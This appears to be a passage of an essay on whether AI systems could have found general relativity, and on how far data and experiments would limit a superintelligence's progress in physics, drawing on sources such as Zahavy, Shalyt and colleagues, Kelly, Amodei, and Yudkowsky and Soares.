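*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids the shortage of old text by testing current models. It restates known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and asks the models to reconstruct the solutions. The models keep their full ability, but they may recognise a discovery despite the new wording and recall the answer, as models did on the SciLaws-Bench problem about light absorption.

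### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls language models "structurally incapable" of the step Einstein took. He thinks this obstacle is more fundamental than size.

He argues that such models learn by reducing the difference between their predictions and the data, and that Newton's law of gravity left almost no difference to reduce. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit, but they could explain this with an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A program that looks for patterns would therefore have had no reason to try curved spacetime. It would more likely have added the planet, since curved geometry complicates a theory before simplifying it.

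Zahavy argues that deduction couldn't have supplied the step either, because it works out the consequences of existing axioms and Einstein needed new ones. He attributes Einstein's success to abduction, guided by the imagined experience of free fall. Zahavy argues that falling is only a word to a language model. He recommends giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable and seeing what happens.

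Zahavy concedes that an AI that searched the scientific literature for inconsistencies could notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and that it could find the mistake about weak fields that delayed Einstein by dropping one assumption at a time. But he maintains that a language model could not have thought of the assumptions, above all the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.

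### Errors that were there to find

Zahavy is right about the error if a program averages over all the data. Mercury's unexplained motion was less than one per cent of its motion observed from the Earth, and most other planetary observations fitted well. But comparing each discrepancy with its measurement uncertainty would reveal a serious problem. If the uncertainty of five arcseconds in Einstein's figure of 45 is one standard error, the discrepancy is nine standard errors, or about 58 bits of evidence against Newton's law with no extra matter near the Sun.

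Astronomers had also tried changing the law of gravity itself. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would fit if gravity weakened with the power 2.00000016 of the distance instead of the square. Zahavy expects this kind of adjustment from a pattern-finding program. However, it would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds per century, and within about ten years Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out. Eclipse photographs had meanwhile failed to show Vulcan. Seeliger's dust was still a possible explanation in 1911, so astronomers didn't have to give up Newton's theory, but their data contained a large anomaly and evidence against two of the obvious fixes.

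The conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity was another signal, and it needed no new measurements. Zahavy considers it weak because nobody had to replace Newton's law to predict anything. But a program can be designed to look for contradictions. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that adopts provisional axioms, works out their consequences and revises the axioms when they contradict one another or the data. It would have an error to reduce even where every prediction was accurate. Nordström's theory, a human answer to the same conflict, shows that such a search can produce a serious theory of gravity, but also that the first consistent theory it finds may be wrong.

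The claim that the step requires physical experience is the least secure part of the argument. If Norton is right that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form, then the lift has premises that someone can write down. The most important of them, that all bodies fall alike, had been in print for centuries. Nor is the lift the only route to the theory, since the derivation from a massless spin-2 field needs nobody in a box. (Physicists found it decades later and knew where they were going, so it doesn't show that anyone would have taken this route first.)

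Current models also make small abductive steps, as GPT-6 Astra did with the red ball that moved by itself. Explaining one odd movement is much easier than rethinking gravity, but the example is some evidence that language models can do abduction. They may still not do it well enough to find relativity.

### Prediction without theory

Shalyt and colleagues agree that something is missing but don't think it is creativity. They cite two mathematical results from 2026. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by combining techniques from two fields, and Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that people understood only afterwards. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the study of the orbit-predicting network, calls the Erdős result a genuine conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

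Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories: new solutions and predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. They list AI discoveries in the first two categories but none in the third.

They suspect the hard part is choosing among ideas. A large search produces plenty of novel ones, but a physicist has to judge which are worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so a model has little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards what most experts would say, whereas Einstein worked on relativity for a decade. The weaker models' poor choices on SciLaws-Bench partly support this, but the leading models chose much better, which suggests that at least this modest kind of judgement improves with other abilities.

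Shalyt and colleagues also worry that AI seems to be reversing the path astronomy took from prediction to explanation. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles, Kepler found equations for the planets' orbits, and Newton and Einstein explained such equations with general principles. In AI, early programs such as BACON produced equations, while the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without producing any law. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to what researchers have chosen to build.

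The trend is less worrying than it sounds. BACON found its equations in small tables that people had prepared, so later systems did not lose an understanding that BACON had. Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that proteins and weather may have no short law to find. Their list of new equations includes formulas for particle collisions that researchers found with language models in 2026.

### What would settle the dispute

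An AI that derived general relativity from the 1911 record would meet Hassabis's standard but would barely weaken Zahavy's argument, because the equivalence of gravity and acceleration had already been published and Zahavy accepts that a model could do much of the rest. To refute him, a model would have to propose the equivalence from a record that includes special relativity but stops before Einstein's 1907 review, without a prompt that mentions an elevator.

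A model's failure would be more informative if testers ran it both with and without the equivalence principle. If it reached Einstein's equations whenever it had the principle, but never proposed the principle in thousands of attempts without it, that would be good evidence for Zahavy's claim about the missing step. If it failed both ways, the more likely explanation would be that it couldn't do the physics or the mathematics. Hla's model failed even with the lift supplied, so its failure doesn't support Zahavy's claim.

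The testers would also have to decide what counts as success. Mullainathan recommends judging an AI's theories by how simple they are and how much they explain, as well as how accurately they predict. Accuracy alone would be a poor standard here, because Newton's law, with some dust assumed near the Sun, fitted the observations of 1911 about as well as general relativity does.

Shalyt and colleagues think that rediscovering relativity under these conditions would show that an AI can find principles as well as make predictions. If AI systems could do that, and could also find simple laws in invented worlds, but still produced nothing comparable in present-day physics, the researchers would begin to suspect that the difficulty lay in physics itself. The undiscovered theories might be too complicated to state briefly, or impossible to test with any experiment people can carry out.

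## How fast a superintelligence could master physics

How quickly a superintelligence could master physics depends on which of three tasks we mean. The first is to learn the physics that people have already written down. The second is to find laws that existing measurements favour but nobody has noticed. Measurements of Mercury's orbit, for example, favoured general relativity for half a century before Einstein proposed it. The third is to find laws on which no existing measurement has any bearing, which requires building an instrument and waiting for its results. A theory that nobody can test would be as much of a problem for a superintelligence as for human physicists, but much of physics can be tested.

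### Learning what people have written down

Suppose the physics literature amounts to five million papers of 10,000 tokens each, or 50 billion tokens in total. Llama 3's training data was 300 times that size, so reading is clearly not the bottleneck in mastering physics.

Understanding is harder to measure, but current models have come a long way. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test called TheoPhysEval. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 problems that other physicists had solved but never published. Each would take a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent of them. When Raju's team showed it the human solutions to the rest, its responses attributed the disagreements to human mistakes, correctly in all but one case. It finished with 49 out of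 50, at an average of less than three dollars per correct answer. In October a Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

Some lower scores on older tests were due to flaws in the tests. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 model answers that six widely used tests had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors.

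The written record has gaps and mistakes. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions in Raju's test, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it has comments on nearly all of them. Experimenters also know things they have never written down, such as how to tell when a detector is malfunctioning. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations in general have such unwritten knowledge, and that AI will have to learn it on the job.

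A superintelligence would find a theory it had discovered itself harder to learn than an old one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that today's models learn an idea from many tutorials and worked examples, and hardly at all from the paper that introduced it. A new theory doesn't have that material yet. Physicists, for example, understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. The essay, which is about AI research rather than physics, predicts that this problem will slow progress but not stop it, since a model can write its own examples or learn to manage with fewer.

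### Laws that existing data already favour

In 1868 the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström published precise wavelengths for four colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Seventeen years later Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for them:

λ = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

Balmer's formula, λ = 364.56 n²/(n² − 4), gives the wavelengths in nanometres of hydrogen's four visible spectral lines to better than one part in 10,000 when n is 3, 4, 5 and 6. Anyone could have found it in 1868, and a modern equation-finding program would need almost no time to find it in so small a table. Nobody explained the formula until 1913, when Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom.

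Archives contain unnoticed events as well as unnoticed formulas. In 2007, astronomers searching six-year-old recordings from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia found a burst of radio waves lasting a few thousandths of a second. It was the first known fast radio burst, and astronomers have since recorded many more. A superintelligence could search every such archive at once and would very likely find something people had missed.

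A superintelligence would also find many false laws. If it tries a billion wrong formulas on one table, about a thousand of them will pass a test that only one wrong formula in a million passes. It can hold back part of the data for checking, as the researchers do in *That Alien Message*, but that part is a fresh test only once. After that it needs new measurements, much as astronomers needed Neptune's orbit to show that the Titius–Bode rule was wrong.

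An archive also can't supply data that nobody kept. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, bunches of protons cross tens of millions of times per second. Each of the two largest detectors saves data from at most a few thousand of those crossings per second. Programs select them using rules that reflect what physicists expected to be interesting, and the data from the other crossings are lost.

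Most AI results in physics from 2026 needed no new data because they concern the consequences of known theories. Wehlen (2026), in *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations*, reports that language models proposed better algorithms for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. Dumé (2026) describes another such case in *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*. A formula for the concentration of dark matter, which Shalyt and colleagues list among AI's new equations, comes closer to a new law, but an AI program found it in simulation output.

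Two larger results are mathematical. According to 任 (2026), in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*, Claude solved an open problem about black holes, and OpenAI proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem. Yang–Mills theory describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, and the proof shows that the theory is mathematically well defined. The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Steed (2026), in *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*. Physicists had long assumed the result, so it changes none of their predictions. According to both articles, AI has yet to lead a major discovery in physics.

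### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics shows how far reasoning can go without observation. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community soon confirmed it.

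A computer can check whether a proof follows from the axioms, so an AI can try and discard as many proofs as its computing power allows, without waiting for anything outside the data centre. The proof checker Lean can also check the mathematics of a physical theory, but it can't check whether the theory is true of the world.

Quantum gravity, which seeks a theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, already has this problem. Steed mentions a researcher who used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach that neither an experiment nor a proof checker can test. More such proposals will probably follow. 任 reports that submissions to the main online archive for theoretical particle physics have risen by about 30 per cent in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8 per cent.

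### Why low energies reveal little about high ones

The difficulty with quantum gravity comes from the energies involved. Suppose a heavy, undiscovered particle carries a force between familiar ones. Write its mass as an energy, M, and let g stand for how strongly it acts on matter. In a collision with an energy E well below M, its effect is proportional to

g² / (M² − E²) = (g² / M²) × (1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …)

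Low-energy experiments can measure the constant that sets the size of an undiscovered particle's main effect, but that constant depends only on the ratio of the particle's coupling strength g to its mass M. A heavy particle that interacts strongly therefore looks the same as a lighter one that interacts weakly. The terms that would distinguish them shrink as a power of E/M, where E is the energy of the experiment.

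The weak force causes a kind of radioactivity called beta decay. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described it with a single constant, as if the particles involved all met at one point. The force is actually carried by a particle called the W boson, whose mass is about 80 GeV (one GeV is roughly the mass of a proton, written as an energy). A typical beta decay releases about 0.001 GeV, so the first correction to Fermi's theory is between one and two parts in ten billion. No study of beta decay at that time could have measured the W boson's mass from such a small correction.

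Reasoning did show where to look. Fermi's formula gives probabilities greater than one at energies of several hundred GeV, so something new had to appear at lower energies. In 1983 physicists at CERN found the W boson in collisions at 540 GeV.

The same kind of reasoning implies that general relativity and quantum mechanics need a new theory at the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV. The LHC reaches about 10⁴ GeV. The table shows the size of the E²/M² correction at the LHC for new laws at three scales. It also uses the measurement rule from the falling apple to estimate how many collisions would make the correction equal one standard error, which is about 1/d² for a correction of relative size d.

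| Scale of the new law (GeV) | Size of the correction | Collisions needed | Time at a billion collisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 3,000 years |
| 10¹⁹ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ times the age of the universe |

Even these times are far too short, because few collisions involve the full energy and because errors common to all collisions would stop the precision from improving long before it reached one part in ten billion.

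Producing Planck-scale collisions directly looks no easier. With magnets of a given strength, the energy of a ring-shaped collider grows in proportion to its circumference. The LHC is 27 kilometres around, so a ring that reached the Planck scale of 10¹⁹ GeV would be nearly 3,000 light years around. A superintelligence might invent magnets ten times as strong, but the ring would still be about 300 light years around.

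Some suppressed effects can still be tested because they build up over long distances. In certain theories of quantum gravity, light of energy E travels slower than low-energy light by a fraction E/M, where M is the Planck energy. For a 31 GeV photon that fraction is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which adds up to a delay of about a second over a journey of seven billion years. In 2009 a NASA space telescope recorded a photon of this energy, from about that distance, less than a second after the start of the gamma-ray burst that produced it, which makes a delay of that size unlikely. If the fraction were E²/M² instead, the delay would be a few billionths of a billionth of a second, too short for any telescope to detect.

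Watching many particles for a long time also helps. Some theories predict that protons very occasionally decay, at a rate inversely proportional to the fourth power of M. A Japanese detector holds 50,000 tonnes of water, which contains over 10³⁴ protons. It has detected no decays, which is evidence against several theories with new laws near 10¹⁵ GeV. The whole argument applies only to heavy particles, however. A light particle that hardly interacts with anything, as dark matter may be, could turn up in a small and very sensitive instrument.

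### Waiting for instruments

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he says "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He argues that thinking about old fission experiments would not produce a working fusion reactor in a day, that cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Even fast simulations, he says, must be tested against reality, which can't be done quickly. He accepts that a super AI would speed up science.

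Kelly's essay ridicules a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours. DeepMind's AlphaFold, announced in 2020, has since achieved part of this. It predicts the shapes of most natural proteins quickly and often very accurately. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, so it found what existing data already contained. Kelly underestimated how much could be found that way, but he was right that somebody had to collect the data.

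The histories of the LHC and LIGO support him on particle physics. Physicists began planning the LHC in 1984, and CERN approved it in 1994. It produced its first collisions in 2009 and led to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. It took this long even though it reused an earlier machine's tunnel. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, started construction in 1994 and ran from 2002 to 2010 without detecting any waves. Its builders then installed better detectors, which picked up the first wave in 2015.

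LIGO's first detectors weren't sensitive enough to detect gravitational waves, and a superintelligence might have saved years by starting with the second set. It could also speed up planning. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* mentions that CERN spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. But even in its final form, that collider would reach only about 10⁵ GeV, roughly ten times the LHC's energy, and the Planck scale is about 10¹⁵ times the LHC's energy.

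Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land, and asking how much a little more of it would add when other things are scarce. He lists five things that can be scarce or fixed: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of complex systems, what people will permit, and the laws of physics. Particle physics is his example of scarce data. Physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

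Chaos limits how far ahead a system can be predicted. If small errors in a forecast grow tenfold every five days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only 15 days.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter thought he still gave the limits too much weight and asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed them up or avoid them. The commenter has a point about most of biology and engineering, but the table above gives a fairly good reason for such confidence about the Planck scale.

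### How much experiment careful thought could replace

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the fullest case that experiments would hold a superintelligence back less than people expect. It first concedes that speeding up one part of a task doesn't shorten the rest. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts it to 72 minutes, but no car could cut it below an hour.

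Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If waiting takes up a fraction w of a project and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

If waiting takes up one-tenth of a project's time, even a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as ours could speed the project up at most tenfold. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a mind would work to reduce the waiting time, and they suggest several ways to do it.

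A superintelligence could notice that old observations already contain the answer. Proponents of this idea cite the 1919 eclipse, saying that the world waited eight years for this test of general relativity even though Mercury's orbit had already shown careful thinkers that the theory was right. Mercury's orbit was good evidence for a theory already among a few candidates. But eight years before the eclipse was 1911, when general relativity did not yet exist, and an earlier eclipse measurement could have steered Einstein away from the *Entwurf* theory.

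A superintelligence could also choose its experiments better. In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed a test of whether gravity obeys quantum mechanics that would work at energies far below the Planck energy. The experimenter puts two tiny masses side by side, each in a quantum superposition of two places, and checks whether their gravity alone can entangle them (link their quantum states). The masses must be much heavier than anything physicists have put in such a state, so a better experimenter might bring the test forward by years. A positive result would be a great discovery, but nearly every theory of quantum gravity predicts it, so it would give physicists little help in choosing between them.

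Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest replacing one slow test with many quick, unreliable ones. This works only if the tests have independent errors and can run side by side, without needing one another's results. They cite the Human Genome Project, which used improved methods to map most of the genome in its final two years. That is a fair example of people removing a bottleneck, but the job divides easily into pieces, and the whole project still took 13 years instead of the planned 15.

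Simulation can replace experiments where physicists know the laws. Engineers already train some robots entirely in simulation. The laws that govern atoms in ordinary matter are also well established, but applying them can take too much computation. An exact quantum description of n particles with two states each takes 2ⁿ numbers, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximations often work, but someone has to check them against real materials. A simulation also contains only the laws its programmer included, except by accident.

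A builder who is unsure of a theory can make something that works either way. A GPS test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a correction for Einstein's relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and switched it on. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this slightly inaccurately, saying that the first GPS satellites carried two clocks, one with the correction and one without. The test settled the question, but the engineers knew both possibilities in advance and had a satellite to put the clock in.

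### When the experiment needs patients

Medicine is further from fundamental physics, but it gives the clearest measurement of how much time thinking saves. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a fatal scarring of the lungs), and to pick the protein it acts on. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that AI can get from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. After that, he says, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

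The early results were encouraging. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Patients on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, but AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the placebo figure a margin of error of almost 100 millilitres either way. Insilico therefore needs a bigger trial, and in September 2026 it dosed the first of 320 patients. It plans to enrol the last in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030.

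Finding patients takes 26 of those 48 months, treating the last of them and collecting the results takes 13, and the application and approval take nine. Better organisation could greatly shorten enrolment and the approval process. The treatment lasts 52 weeks because the disease develops slowly, so even with instant enrolment and approval, this design would take a year. A superintelligence might find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicted how patients would do after a year, but someone would have to follow patients for a year at least once to show that it was reliable.

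Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits like this apply to most important uses of AI. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn by crashing freely. Experiments on people and institutions can do social harm, so societies will limit how many are run. This argument is strong for drugs and economic policy. It is much weaker in physics, where more proton collisions cost money but nobody objects to them.

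In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan accepts that truly convincing simulations, or skills that carry over from games to open-ended tasks, would be evidence against such a limit.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* uses Yudkowsky and Soares's own reasoning against them. They write that any mind that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build self-replicating factories. Yet they also argue that people can't reliably design an AI to behave as intended, because AI systems are too complex. Engineers can read every number in a neural network and know exactly how training adjusts it, but they still can't predict much of what the network will do. A cell might be just as hard to predict for someone who knew all its chemistry. A superintelligence would surely be better than people at predicting both, but we can only guess how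 much better.

The laws that would take longest to find may have the least practical use. A chemical reaction involves about 10⁻⁹ GeV per molecule, so by the E²/M² rule a new law at the Planck scale would alter it by about one part in 10⁵⁶. A superintelligence could be almost as good an engineer or doctor without understanding quantum gravity. It would have more difficulty working out what the known laws imply in a particular case, such as a patient's lungs.
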